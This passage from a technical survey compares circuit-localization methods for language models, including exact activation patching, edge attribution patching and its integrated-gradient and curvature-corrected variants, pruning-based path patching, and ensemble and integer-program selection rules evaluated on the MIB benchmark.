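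Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, study a related task in which a box can receive a second object. They score each object separately, based on the logarithm of its probability. They find one circuit by ranking heads by their effect on the object from the opening description, and another by ranking them by their effect on the added object. With a single score for the whole answer, a head that raises one object's probability and lowers the other's could look unimportant.

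Other researchers reduce computation by ranking only some of the connections. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) first selects important heads, then uses path patching to score every pair in which one head comes before the other. This shows how strongly the selected heads depend on one another, but it can't recover a head that the first selection missed. In GPT-2 small, selecting heads by their direct effects in the intact model would have missed most of the backup name movers.

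## Comparisons of cheaper scores with exact patching

In the case studies, researchers mostly scored attention heads. Models have far more edges than heads, and Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* that exact patching needs one forward pass for each edge. On 100 pairs of prompts, that makes about 3.25 million passes for GPT-2 small and about 18 million for Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has 179,749 edges.

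ACDC, the automated search from 2023 that drops weak edges, still patches exactly, one edge at a time, so it saves the researcher time but doesn't reduce the computation. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, write that the number of passes grows exponentially with the number of nodes. That seems too pessimistic, because a search that tests each edge once needs about as many passes as there are edges, which grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes. Still, exact patching took so much compute that they could use it to rank edges only in a small four-layer model.

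### One gradient for every edge

Syed and colleagues introduced edge attribution patching (EAP) to avoid the separate runs. It has four steps.

1. Run the model on the counterfactual input and store every node's output.
2. Do the same on the original input.
3. Run one backward pass from the metric. This calculates the gradient at every node's input, which is how fast the metric changes as each number there changes.
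4. For each edge, multiply the change in the sender's output by the gradient at the receiver.

The method assumes that the metric changes in a straight line. Patching the edge from $u$ to $v$ changes the input of $v$, written $h_v$, by $z'_u - z_u$, where $z_u$ is the sender's output on the original input and $z'_u$ its output on the counterfactual one. If the slope stays constant over that change, then

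$$M_{\text{patched}} \approx M_{\text{original}} + (z'_u - z_u) \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial h_v}$$

and the contribution score is

$$\text{score}(u \to v) \approx (z_u - z'_u) \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial h_v}$$

Since a receiver's input is a sum, all the edges into it share the same gradient. Each pair of prompts therefore takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many edges there are. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) scored all the edges of GPT-2 small on 100 examples in 1.6 seconds on one GPU.

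EAP can't use the KL divergence between the patched and original outputs, the metric ACDC's developers recommended, because every edge would get a score of zero. This divergence is zero when nothing is patched and can never be negative, so it is at its minimum on the original run, where its gradient is zero. Syed and colleagues use task metrics such as the logit difference instead.

### When the gradient is flat

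The same problem can affect a single edge under any metric. Suppose a receiver with input $h$ adds $\min(h, 1)$ to the metric, so its effect stops growing once $h$ reaches 1. The sender's output is 3 on the original input and 0 on the counterfactual one, and the receiver has no other input. Patching the edge lowers the metric by 1, so the exact score is 1. But the slope at 3 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero.

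EAP-IG, which Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov proposed in their 2024 paper on faithfulness, averages the gradient over $m$ points between the two inputs:

$$\text{score}(u \to v) \approx (z_u - z'_u) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial M}{\partial h_v}\bigg|_{k/m}$$

Here $k/m$ is how far the run has moved from the counterfactual input to the original. The "IG" stands for integrated gradients, an older method of explaining a network's output. In the example, the points near the counterfactual end lie on the slope:

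| Method | Average slope | Score |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0 | 0 |
| EAP-IG with 5 points | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| EAP-IG with 10 points | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Exact patching | – | 1 |

When several edges are involved, EAP-IG doesn't always approach the exact score. Suppose the same receiver has two senders, and each sends 1 on the original input and 0 on the counterfactual one. The receiver's input is 2, and patching either edge lowers it only to 1, which leaves the metric unchanged. The exact and EAP scores are therefore zero for both edges. EAP-IG moves the two senders together, so the receiver's input goes from 0 to 2, and the metric's slope is 1 over the first half of that path. Each edge gets about 0.5, and the two scores add up to the total effect of 1. Zhang and Wang note that, in general, EAP-IG mixes interactions between components into each score, so it measures something different from the isolated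 effect. That seems like an advantage in this example, because the exact scores miss both edges.

### How closely the orders agree

Syed and colleagues compared EAP with exact scores on the docstring task, in which a model continues the documentation of a Python function with the right argument name. The exact scores accounted for only 27% of the variation in the estimates (R² = 0.27), and EAP typically made an edge look about twice as important as it was. For the edges with the worst errors, the researchers moved the edge's value gradually toward the counterfactual one and found that the curve flattened, so the starting slope overestimated the final change.

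EAP nevertheless found circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks, judged against circuits that other researchers had found by hand. This is surprising because EAP only approximates the operation that ACDC performs. One possible reason is that the hand-found circuits don't give exact edge scores, and Syed and colleagues acknowledge that such circuits are imperfect. On the docstring task, running EAP first and ACDC on the remaining edges worked better than EAP alone.

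For ranking, the order of the scores matters more than their size. Zhang and Wang ranked attention heads by average absolute score and used Kendall's rank correlation to compare the order with that from exact patching. The correlation is the proportion of pairs of heads that are in the same order in both rankings, minus the proportion in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The last column converts it into the proportion of pairs in the same order, ignoring ties.

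| Model and task | Heads | Kendall correlation | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 384 | 0.35 | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 1,024 | 0.41 | 70% |
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 144 | 0.57 | 78% |
| Pythia-410M, greater-than | 384 | 0.58 | 79% |
| Gemma-2-2B, IOI | 208 | 0.65 | 83% |
| GPT-2 small, greater-than | 144 | 0.69 | 84% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual statements | 208 | 0.72 | 86% |

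Zhang and Wang call the estimated rankings strong. That overstates the result for Pythia-410M, where about a third of the pairs of heads are in the wrong order, although many of these pairs probably involve heads that hardly matter. The correlations are also computed from absolute scores, so they don't measure whether the estimates have the right sign, such as a positive estimate for a head that helps.

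Errors near the top of the list are more serious for circuit discovery. On IOI in GPT-2 small, head 4.11 ranks 7th by exact patching but 27th by the estimate, which puts its effect at 0.174 instead of 0.765. Someone who built a circuit from the top 26 heads, the size of the published one, would leave it out. (Zhang and Wang describe it as a duplicate token head, but the published circuit has it as a previous token head. They also swap the labels of heads 9.9 and 10.7. This doesn't affect the scores.)

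### Correcting for curvature

An example from Edin and colleagues shows where such errors come from. An attention head's query and key both depend on the same vector in the residual stream. If that vector is a single number $X$, with query $4X$ and key $5X$, their product is $20X^2$. When $X$ is 3 on the original input and 0 on the counterfactual one, the product falls from 180 to 0. But the slope at 3 is 120, so a linear estimate gives a fall of 360.

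The correction by Zhang and Wang takes account of how the slope itself changes. Let $a$ be a component's output on the original input and $\delta$ the change that patching makes to it. Then

$$M(a + \delta) - M(a) \approx \nabla M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^{\top} H \delta$$

The first term on the right is the straight-line estimate. The second term measures curvature in the direction of the patch, using the Hessian $H$, the table of all second derivatives. In the example, $\delta$ is −3 and the second derivative is 40, so the two terms are −360 and +180. Their sum is −180, which is exactly right. The contribution score has the opposite sign, so it is 180.

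The full Hessian would be enormous, but the formula needs only its product with $\delta$, which takes one extra backward pass. The gradient must be computed through the whole downstream network. Zhang and Wang found almost no relation between a neuron's own curvature and the curvature of its effect on the output, and correcting for the neuron's own curvature alone made the estimates much worse.

The same two terms give a reliability score:

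$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^{\top} H \delta|}{2\,|\nabla M \cdot \delta|}$$

This ratio is the size of the correction divided by the size of the original estimate, or 0.5 in the example. A value near 1 means curvature could cancel the estimate or double it. Head 4.11 had a ratio of 1.32, and the correction raised its estimated effect to 0.404 and its rank to 12th. In a test on Pythia-410M, flagging every component with a ratio above 0.3 caught 89% of those whose estimates were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large.

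For large changes a single correction can overshoot, so Zhang and Wang also split the change into five smaller steps and correct each one. They measure the average error on the five heads with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact scores:

| Model and task | Straight line | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
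| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual statements | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

The one-step correction barely changed the overall order of the heads, raising Kendall correlation by at most 0.015. It helped mostly near the top of the ranking, and by varying amounts. On the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, the five-step version raised the proportion of the top five heads recovered from 70% to 83%, but still found only 54% of the top 20.

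Curvature may not explain all of the error that remains on factual statements. As a comparison, Zhang and Wang averaged each head's gradient over points between its two values while holding the other heads fixed, which should recover the exact effect given enough points. With ten points, the error was still 40.6% on Gemma-2-2B, and on Pythia-410M, using 35 points instead of ten didn't reduce the error.

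Correcting heads one at a time is also usually slower than patching them exactly, because each correction takes at least one backward pass, while each exact patch takes one forward pass. The correction saves time only if a single calculation serves all the heads. The paper describes such a calculation, but multiplying the Hessian by the changes in all heads at once adds terms for the interactions between them, so the result is no longer each head's isolated effect. For a short list of flagged heads, exact patching would be simpler. Zhang and Wang mention a newer method, Guided-AP, that patches a few components exactly and uses the errors it finds to correct the other estimates.

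### Gradients that allow for interactions

Edin and colleagues think the isolated effect is often the wrong target. They describe a form of self-repair inside a single attention head. Suppose the head gives two positions a weight of 0.5 each and a third position almost none. The first two positions hold the value 1 and the third holds 0, so the head's output is 1. If a researcher suppresses the attention score of one of the first two, the softmax (the function that turns scores into weights that sum to 1) moves its weight to the other, and the output is still 1. Suppressing both moves the weight to the third position, and the output drops to 0.

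The gradient misses this as well. For the attention score $a_j$ it is

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \ne j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

where $z$ is the model's output, $s_k$ is the weight on position $k$, and $g_k$ is how much the output depends on that weight. The two important positions have the same $g$, so their term is zero. The third position has a different $g$ but almost no weight, so its term is close to zero too. Here EAP and exact patching agree, and both make an important attention score look irrelevant.

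Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), uses the EAP formula but changes the backward pass in three ways.

- It recalculates the attention weights with a higher softmax temperature, which spreads them more evenly. If the three scores were 5, 5 and 0, the temperature of 2 that they use would raise the third position's weight from 0.3% to 3.9%, so the gradient would no longer almost vanish.
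- It treats the scaling factor in each normalisation step as fixed. Otherwise, patching one component makes the model scale up the others, which hides part of the effect.
- It halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. In the query–key example, this turns 360 into the correct 180.

To check the first change, Edin and colleagues looked at cases they had identified as self-repair, which they found in every input they tested. In these cases, they suppressed the two largest attention scores separately and then together. The joint effect was consistently larger than the sum of the separate effects, and the modified gradient estimated the joint effect more closely than the ordinary gradient did.

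Zhang and Wang found that GIM matched exact single-head patching less closely than the straight-line estimate did on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. For IOI in GPT-2 small, GIM's error on the top five heads was 54.7%, compared with 18.1% for the straight-line estimate. In a smaller test that covered all heads in Pythia-410M, GIM had the lower median error. A method that is worse at predicting single-head effects can evidently still be better at choosing helpful edges, since GIM's circuits had a higher average CPR than those of EAP or EAP-IG on the benchmark that Mueller and colleagues built.

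GIM assumes that all interacting attention scores change together, which may be false for a particular patch. It also halves the gradient on the assumption that both factors depend equally on the patched component, but a head's output may affect a query much more than a key. Edin and colleagues acknowledge both limitations and say that the choice between joint and separate effects depends on the causal question.

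### Pruning before patching

Another way to save time is to patch exactly but test fewer parts. In Accelerated Path Patching (APP), Andersen and colleagues discard the heads that look least promising and run automatic path patching, with its adaptive threshold, on the rest. They use two pruning scores and keep every head that passes either one. The first is FLAP, an existing method for making models smaller, which combines the size of a head's weights with its activity. The second is their own variant, which replaces the activity with its change between the two inputs:

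$$\tilde{S} = |W| \cdot \lVert X_{\text{original}} - X_{\text{counterfactual}} \rVert_2$$

A head that behaves the same way on both inputs gets a low score. They combine the two because some heads matter for a task even though their activity hardly changes.

They report that pruning cuts the search space by 56% on average. Their table for the individual models and tasks suggests a larger average reduction of about 65%, with a range of 56% to 74%. They report a speed-up over full path patching of 59.63% to 93.27%. The top figure corresponds to 14.87 times fewer arithmetic operations, and running time fell in a similar pattern.

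The overlap with full path patching is "substantial", as the abstract describes it, for IOI in GPT-2 small but not in general. In this selection from the paper's results, recall is the proportion of the full method's heads that APP also found, and precision is the proportion of APP's heads that the full method also found. The last column gives the percentage of the logit difference that each circuit restored.

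| Model and task | Heads, full method | Heads, APP | Recall | Precision | Performance, full → APP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 21 | 19 | 86% | 95% | 97% → 82% |
| GPT-2 small, greater-than | 8 | 18 | 88% | 39% | 80% → 77% |
| GPT-2 large, IOI | 193 | 92 | 48% | 100% | 93% → 68% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, gendered pronouns | 25 | 33 | 44% | 33% | 87% → 61% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, induction | 10 | 6 | 40% | 67% | 68% → 65% |

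Across the 20 combinations of model and task, recall ranged from 34% to 88% and precision from 33% to 100%. Average performance was 70.4% for APP and 76.0% for the full method. Recall can be low because path patching can't recover a head that pruning has already discarded. Low precision is more surprising, but the adaptive threshold probably contributes to it, since removing heads changes the mean and spread of the scores and therefore the cut-off. Andersen and colleagues also chose the threshold settings separately for each circuit, so some differences may have little to do with pruning.

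Full path patching doesn't always find the best circuit. For gendered pronouns in GPT-2 large, APP's circuit performed better than full path patching's (80% compared with 74%) with 23 heads instead of 73. The comparison covers only attention heads, so it doesn't show whether APP works for tasks that rely on MLP layers.

### Path scores that sum to the output

Liu and colleagues' gradient-based path score, complete path contribution, applies the idea behind EAP-IG to individual paths. The scores sum to the total effect because the chain rule splits each small change in the output into one term per path. The contribution of an edge or a node is the sum of the scores of the paths through it.

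A toy network that computes $a + b - ab$ shows how this differs from path patching. Both inputs are 1, their counterfactual values are 0, and the output is 1. Patching the four paths one at a time gives scores that sum to 0, because the two paths through the product $ab$ are each assigned all of its effect. Restoring the paths one at a time in a fully patched network gives scores that sum to 2, because those two paths are assigned none of it. The complete contributions assign half of the effect to each of the two paths and sum to 1.

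Path contributions can add up to the right total even if some of their partial sums don't match the results of patching experiments. In the four-path network from the earlier sections, the two paths through $f_1$ contribute −0.67 and −1.33, and their sum of −2 equals the effect of patching both. But the two paths through $f_0$ contribute +2 and −1.33, which sum to 0.67, while patching the node $f_0$ has no effect.

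Liu and colleagues tested how closely contributions match patching effects in a network that classifies handwritten digits and has three hidden layers of 128 neurons. They chose one first-layer neuron that is active on images of the digit 3 but contributes little to that answer. It has 16,384 paths to each output. For the 100 paths with the largest contributions, they measured the patching effect in 3,001 situations, with different random sets of the other first-layer neurons also patched. The contributions stayed close to the patching effects, with gaps much smaller than many of the differences between situations.

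For each of the 100 combinations of a digit and an output, they then patched all of the neuron's positive paths at once, all of its negative paths at once, and all 16,384 together. Each time, the joint effect was close to the sum of the contributions. This is encouraging, because the positive and negative paths nearly cancel for this neuron and a score for the whole neuron would hide them. But the test is fairly easy, because changing one neuron out of 128 probably leaves most later neurons on the same straight section of their response, where effects add. The experiment gives little evidence about attention heads in a language model, where patching can shift the weights of a whole softmax.

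### Exact scores as a standard

Exact patching is the right standard for predicting what happens when one part changes and the rest of the model stays intact. By that standard, EAP's score of zero for the receiver with the flat response is wrong, because patching the edge lowers the metric by 1. An estimate that disagrees with exact patching for this reason will mislead anyone who relies on the ranking.

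A score that matched exact patching perfectly would still miss what exact single-part scores miss. It would give zero to both of the redundant senders and rank most of GPT-2 small's backup name movers far down the list. Close agreement with exact patching therefore shows that a faster score is a good substitute for that one experiment, but not that the top-ranked parts make a good circuit. The results for GIM suggest that trying to match exact patching can even make it harder to find a good circuit.

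Comparing scores with the effects of patching several parts of the network together would be more informative. Edin and colleagues did this with pairs of attention scores, and Liu and colleagues did it with whole sets of paths. For a ranking of edges, a researcher could patch the top ten together, then the next ten, and check whether the effects match those predicted from the scores. This would take only a few forward passes per pair of prompts, even in a model with too many edges to patch one by one.

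## Benchmark comparisons: one score against several combined

MIB, Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, measures the faithfulness of whole circuits, so it also tests a ranking by patching many parts at once. Three teams entered eight methods in the 2025 BlackboxNLP shared task, a competition that used MIB. Most entries combine several scores or add selection rules to one score, so the results help show whether a single score is enough.

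### Tasks, models and test sets

Besides IOI, the circuit part of MIB has three tasks:

- In MCQA, a multiple-choice task, the prompt states the colour of an object, asks for that colour and lists four options. The model has to give the letter of the right one. Since the prompt contains the answer, the task needs no outside knowledge.
- In the arithmetic task, the model adds or subtracts numbers of up to two digits.
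- ARC consists of grade-school science questions with four options, in an easy set and a harder "challenge" set.

The four models are GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, all with openly available weights. (A fifth model, with a planted circuit, is for a different kind of test.) Mueller and colleagues use a model on a task only if it gets at least 75% of the answers right. That leaves 11 combinations of model and task, if addition and subtraction count as one task.

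| Task | Models | Training prompts | Validation | Public test | Private test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | All four | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| MCQA | Qwen, Gemma, Llama | 110 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Addition | Llama | 34,400 | 4,920 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Subtraction | Llama | 17,400 | 2,484 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| ARC easy | Gemma, Llama | 2,251 | 570 | 1,188 | 1,188 |
| ARC challenge | Llama | 1,119 | 299 | 586 | 586 |

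Each prompt has a fixed counterfactual input, and the logit difference compares the correct answer to the original prompt with the correct answer to the counterfactual. All teams therefore work on the same version of the task.

A team can upload either nine finished circuits, containing from 0.1% to 50% of the edges, or a score for every edge, from which the organisers take the top k. The benchmark then calculates CPR, which rewards circuits that perform well, and CMD, which measures how far the circuits are from matching the model. Teams can also submit rankings of whole nodes, with each node counting as all of its outgoing edges.

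Teams look for circuits on the training prompts and tune their methods on the validation set. They can check results on the public test set as often as they like, but only the organisers can run the private one. The private IOI prompts contain names and objects that don't occur in the public data, so a circuit that only works for certain names would do worse there. The MCQA sets are tiny, with only 50 test prompts, so a difference of a few hundredths between two methods is weak evidence that one is better.

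### Figures that don't belong together

The overview paper, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, labels its result tables as private test scores. It lists a CPR of 1.85 on IOI in GPT-2 small for EAP-IG-inputs, the strongest of the older methods. But in *Exploring Ensemble Strategies for Circuit Localization Methods*, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), who took part in the competition, give 1.85 as the public score and 1.89 as the private one. Their figures for Qwen differ in the same way. So the overview's tables seem to compare the private scores of the new entries with the public scores of the older methods.

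Even scores from the same test set can differ between papers. On the public IOI prompts for GPT-2 small, Nikankin and colleagues report a baseline CPR of 2.49 for EAP-IG with greedy construction, compared with 1.85 from Mueller and colleagues. Different construction rules may explain part of the gap. Mondorf and colleagues warn that they couldn't exactly reproduce the published baselines. Comparisons are safest between scores from the same test set and, where possible, the same paper.

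### What single scores achieve

These are public test scores for methods that rank edges or nodes by one number, with CPR first and CMD second:

| Method | GPT-2, IOI | Qwen, IOI | Qwen, MCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25 / 0.75 | 0.28 / 0.72 | 0.27 / 0.73 |
| Exact edge patching | 2.30 / 0.02 | 1.21 / 0.49 | 0.85 / 0.36 |
| EAP | 1.20 / 0.03 | 0.26 / 0.15 | 0.85 / 0.07 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 1.85 / 0.03 | 1.63 / 0.02 | 1.16 / 0.08 |
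| EAP-IG-activations | 1.82 / 0.03 | 1.63 / 0.01 | 0.77 / 0.05 |
| Node attribution with IG | 0.76 / 0.27 | 0.29 / 0.20 | 0.77 / 0.18 |

The two versions of EAP-IG average the gradient over different intermediate points. One moves the input embeddings gradually from the counterfactual prompt to the original, and the other moves the activations inside the model.

Exact edge patching has the highest CPR on IOI in GPT-2 small, at 2.30 compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG-inputs. On Qwen it falls behind on both tasks, and its CMD on IOI is 0.49 compared with 0.02. Exact scores for individual edges evidently don't predict well which edges work together in Qwen. The benchmark has exact patching results for only these three model-task pairs, so we can't tell which pattern is typical.

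Among the older methods in the overview's tables, EAP-IG-inputs has or ties for the best CPR on seven of the 11 combinations. But on MCQA in Llama, ranking whole nodes with integrated gradients gives a CPR of 1.87, compared with 1.05 for EAP-IG-inputs. A plain gradient ranking of nodes, though, does hardly better than chance on IOI in GPT-2 small, with a CPR of 0.28. That may be because a single node uses up the budget of many edges, so a small circuit has room for only a few nodes.

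### Averaging several methods

Mondorf and colleagues suspected that each method is biased towards certain components, and that combining methods would give a more reliable ranking. Their parallel ensemble averages the scores that EAP, EAP-IG-inputs and EAP-IG-activations give to an edge $e$:

$$\bar a(e) = \tfrac{1}{3}\big(a_1(e) + a_2(e) + a_3(e)\big)$$

A plain average of the three scores worked better than a weighted average, the highest score or the lowest score. Taking the highest is roughly like keeping every edge that any of the methods would select, and taking the lowest is roughly like keeping only the edges that all of them would select.

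On the public IOI prompts, the average did better than any of the three methods it combines. Its CPR was 2.06 for GPT-2 small and 1.83 for Qwen, compared with 1.85 and 1.63 for the best single method for each model. The Qwen result is surprising because EAP alone was no better than random there. On MCQA, the average scored 0.99, which is worse than the 1.16 for EAP-IG-inputs alone.

Averaging helps most if the methods make unrelated errors. Suppose the three scores have equally large errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and each pair of errors has correlation $\rho$. The error of the average then has variance

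$$\frac{\sigma^2\,(1 + 2\rho)}{3}$$

Averaging the three methods' scores reduces the typical error by 42% if their errors are unrelated, but by only 7% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. All three methods multiply an activation difference by a gradient, often from the same prompts, so their errors are probably strongly correlated. Mondorf and colleagues suggest using more diverse methods in future. They had tried adding information flow routes, which divides a total score of 1 among the edges into each node, but it did clearly worse than EAP-IG-inputs and they left it out of their final entries.

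The sequential ensemble uses one method as the starting point for edge pruning, which trains a mask that sets how much of each edge's original value gets through.

1. Sort the edges in each layer by absolute EAP-IG-inputs score, and turn each edge's position into a starting probability of keeping it. On average, the mask begins by keeping 5% or 10% of the edges.
2. Train the mask for 1,000 steps. During training, each edge carries a mixture of its original and counterfactual values.
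3. Restore the signs, since a mask value can't be negative. Either reuse the signs from EAP-IG-inputs, or calculate whether opening the mask a little more at that edge would help.

The mask value $z$ of an edge depends on a trained number $\alpha$ and a random number $u$ between 0 and 1:

$$s = \sigma\!\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\log\frac{u}{1-u} + \log \alpha\right), \qquad z = \min\big(1,\ \max(0,\ 1.2\,s - 0.1)\big)$$

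The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The second formula stretches that range slightly and clips the result to stay between 0 and 1, so the mask can close an edge completely ($z = 0$) or open it completely ($z = 1$). Without the stretching, $z$ could only get close to 0 or 1.

The hybrid ensemble is the plain average of four scores, the three from the parallel ensemble and the one from the trained mask. On the private test set, the results were as follows (CPR / CMD):

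| Method | GPT-2, IOI | Qwen, IOI | Qwen, MCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs | 1.89 / 0.02 | 1.73 / 0.01 | 1.15 / 0.05 |
| Parallel | 2.11 / 0.02 | 1.88 / 0.02 | 0.79 / 0.07 |
| Sequential | 2.37 / 0.03 | 1.71 / 0.02 | 1.16 / 0.07 |
| Hybrid | 2.43 / 0.03 | 1.88 / 0.02 | 1.19 / 0.04 |

The hybrid has the highest CPR on all three, tied with the parallel ensemble on IOI in Qwen. The table shows inconsistent gains for the other two ensembles, although Mondorf and colleagues describe them as consistent. The sequential ensemble raises average CPR by 0.16, essentially all of it from GPT-2 small. The parallel ensemble loses as much on MCQA as it gains on IOI.

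None of the ensembles improves average CMD, possibly because of how Mondorf and colleagues tuned the mask. They chose the training settings that minimised CMD − CPR on the validation set. CPR varies by tenths between methods and CMD mostly by hundredths, so in practice this criterion selects for high CPR.

The overview's table gives the hybrid's score on the private set (2.43) and exact patching's score on the public set (2.30). On the public set, the hybrid scores 2.23, slightly below exact patching. But it scores higher than exact patching on both Qwen tasks, with 1.83 against 1.21 on IOI and 1.22 against 0.85 on MCQA.

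The hybrid also averages scores that are on different scales. The three gradient scores estimate a change in the task metric, while a mask value is a number between 0 and 1. If the three gradient methods give an edge 0.02, 0.03 and 0.01 and its signed mask value is 0.9, the average is 0.24, nearly all of it from the mask. Restoring the sign doesn't solve this. Depending on the metric, one method can largely determine the ranking even with equal weights, and the others then matter only when that method scores edges about the same.

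### Combining sign and size

Nikankin and colleagues keep a single set of EAP-IG scores and change what happens afterwards. One of their changes is a compromise between signed and absolute ranking. They choose a number between 0 and 1, the positive–negative ratio (PNR), and fill a circuit of $k$ edges in two stages:

1. Take the $\lceil \text{PNR} \cdot k \rceil$ edges with the highest positive scores. The brackets mean rounding up.
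2. Fill the remaining places by absolute score, whatever the sign.

Suppose five edges score +2.0, −1.9, −1.7, +0.9 and +0.5, and the circuit has room for four. Absolute ranking leaves out +0.5, so half of the selected edges are harmful. With a ratio of 0.75, the rule first takes the three positive edges and then adds −1.9. A ratio of 0 gives the absolute ranking, and a ratio of 1 gives the signed ranking if there are enough positive edges.

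The rule is meant for CMD. It has no use for CPR, because signed ranking already puts the helpful edges first.

### Combining a score with its consistency

The sign of an edge's score can depend on which prompts the researcher uses. Nikankin and colleagues calculated EAP-IG scores on ten samples of the data. Leaving aside edges with an average score close to zero, 9.1% of the edges for IOI in GPT-2 small and 6.5% for MCQA in Qwen had positive scores in some samples and negative scores in others.

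To filter out such edges, they use bootstrapping, a standard way to estimate how much a result depends on the sample. From $N$ training prompts they draw $N$ at random, putting each one back before the next draw, so that some occur twice and others not at all. They repeat this $\tau$ times and score the edges on each new sample. If an edge has mean score $\mu_e$ and standard deviation $\sigma_e$ over the samples, its interval is

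$$\mu_e \pm z\,\frac{\sigma_e}{\sqrt{\tau}}$$

with $z = 1.96$ for a 95% interval. They keep the edge if the whole interval lies on the same side of a fixed threshold, and use $\mu_e$ as its score. In the main experiments $\tau$ is 10.

This interval looks too narrow. The standard deviation across bootstrap samples already estimates the uncertainty of a score, and dividing it by $\sqrt{\tau}$ makes the interval shrink as the computer draws more samples, even though they add no new data. For example, take an edge with a mean of 0.10, a standard deviation of 0.10 and a threshold near zero. The formula gives an interval from 0.04 to 0.16, so the edge passes. Without the division, the interval runs from −0.10 to 0.30, and the edge fails. The filter therefore keeps more doubtful edges than a true 95% interval would.

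### Replacing greedy choice with an integer program

Greedy construction adds one edge at a time and never goes back on a choice. Nikankin and colleagues instead treat the choice of a circuit as an integer linear program, a type of optimisation problem in which the unknowns are whole numbers and all the formulas are sums. Let $x_e$ be 1 if edge $e$ is in the circuit and 0 if not, let $y_v$ be the same for node $v$, and let $a(e)$ be the edge's score. The program looks for the circuit with the highest total score:

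$$\max \sum_{e} a(e)\, x_e$$

It has to satisfy these conditions:

- The circuit has at most $k$ edges: $\sum_e x_e \le k$.
- It contains the input $s$ and the logits $t$: $y_s = y_t = 1$.
- It can contain an edge only if it contains the nodes at both ends: $x_{(u,v)} \le \min(y_u, y_v)$.
- Every node in the circuit except the input has at least one edge coming in: $\sum_{u} x_{(u,v)} \ge y_v$.
- Every node in the circuit except the logits has at least one edge going out: $\sum_{v} x_{(u,v)} \ge y_u$.
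- If the researcher also uses the ratio, enough of the edges are positive: $\sum_{a(e)>0} x_e \ge \text{PNR} \cdot k$.

A transformer's graph has no loops, so if every node has an incoming edge, following these edges backward from any node must lead to the input. Likewise, if every node has an outgoing edge, following those edges forward must lead to the logits. The program therefore can't select the kind of disconnected circuit that greedy construction has to delete.

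For the four-path network from the earlier sections, these are the program's best circuits for each budget, using the absolute scores from patching each edge:

| Edges allowed | Best circuit | Total score | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct path | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Path through f1 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | Path through both layers | 4 | −1 |
| 3 (tied) | Direct path and path through f1 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | Path through f0 and path through both layers | 6 | 1 |

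The program maximises the sum of the edges' separate effects. The circuits are connected, but a higher total doesn't make them more faithful, because faithfulness depends on what the edges do together. With two edges, the total triples and faithfulness drops from 1 to 0. With three edges, two circuits have the same total, but one matches the model and the other gives the opposite output.

The example also shows that an integer program doesn't rank the edges, so it can't be used to find, say, the third most important one. The edge from the input to $f_1$ is in the best circuit with two edges but not in the best one with four.

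### How the selection rules performed

Nikankin and colleagues tested each rule on the validation sets of six combinations. CMD should be low and CPR high.

| Model and task | CMD: greedy | CMD: ratio | CMD: bootstrap | CMD: integer program | CPR: greedy | CPR: bootstrap | CPR: integer program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 0.041 | 0.022 | 0.097 | 0.037 | 2.93 | 3.19 | 2.92 |
| Qwen, IOI | 0.025 | 0.022 | 0.285 | 0.024 | 2.26 | 2.62 | 2.19 |
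| Gemma, IOI | 0.056 | 0.061 | 0.035 | 0.065 | 5.44 | 5.61 | 5.35 |
| Qwen, MCQA | 0.140 | 0.148 | 0.326 | 0.135 | 1.24 | 1.25 | 1.38 |
| Gemma, MCQA | 0.123 | 0.106 | 0.091 | 0.125 | 1.82 | 1.91 | 1.82 |
| Gemma, ARC easy | 0.042 | 0.055 | 0.049 | 0.048 | 1.92 | 1.98 | 1.92 |

Bootstrapping raises CPR on all six, though only barely on MCQA in Qwen. It makes CMD worse on four, including IOI in Qwen, where CMD is more than ten times worse. This is probably because the filter permanently removes many weak edges. A circuit that should contain half of the model's edges may then contain fewer, and the missing edges have a joint effect even if each looks unreliable alone. This matters less for CPR, because a circuit can outperform the model without those edges.

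The number of bootstrap samples also affects the score, but not consistently. On MCQA in Qwen, CPR is 1.39 with five samples, 1.25 with ten and 1.08 with 15, so the filter goes from improving the score to lowering it. This task has only 110 training prompts and 50 validation prompts, so chance may explain the whole change.

The ratio rule nearly halves CMD on IOI in GPT-2 small. Overall, it helps on three model-task combinations and hurts on three. The best ratio differs between models and tasks, and Nikankin and colleagues choose it separately for each combination from nine values between 0.3 and 0.9.

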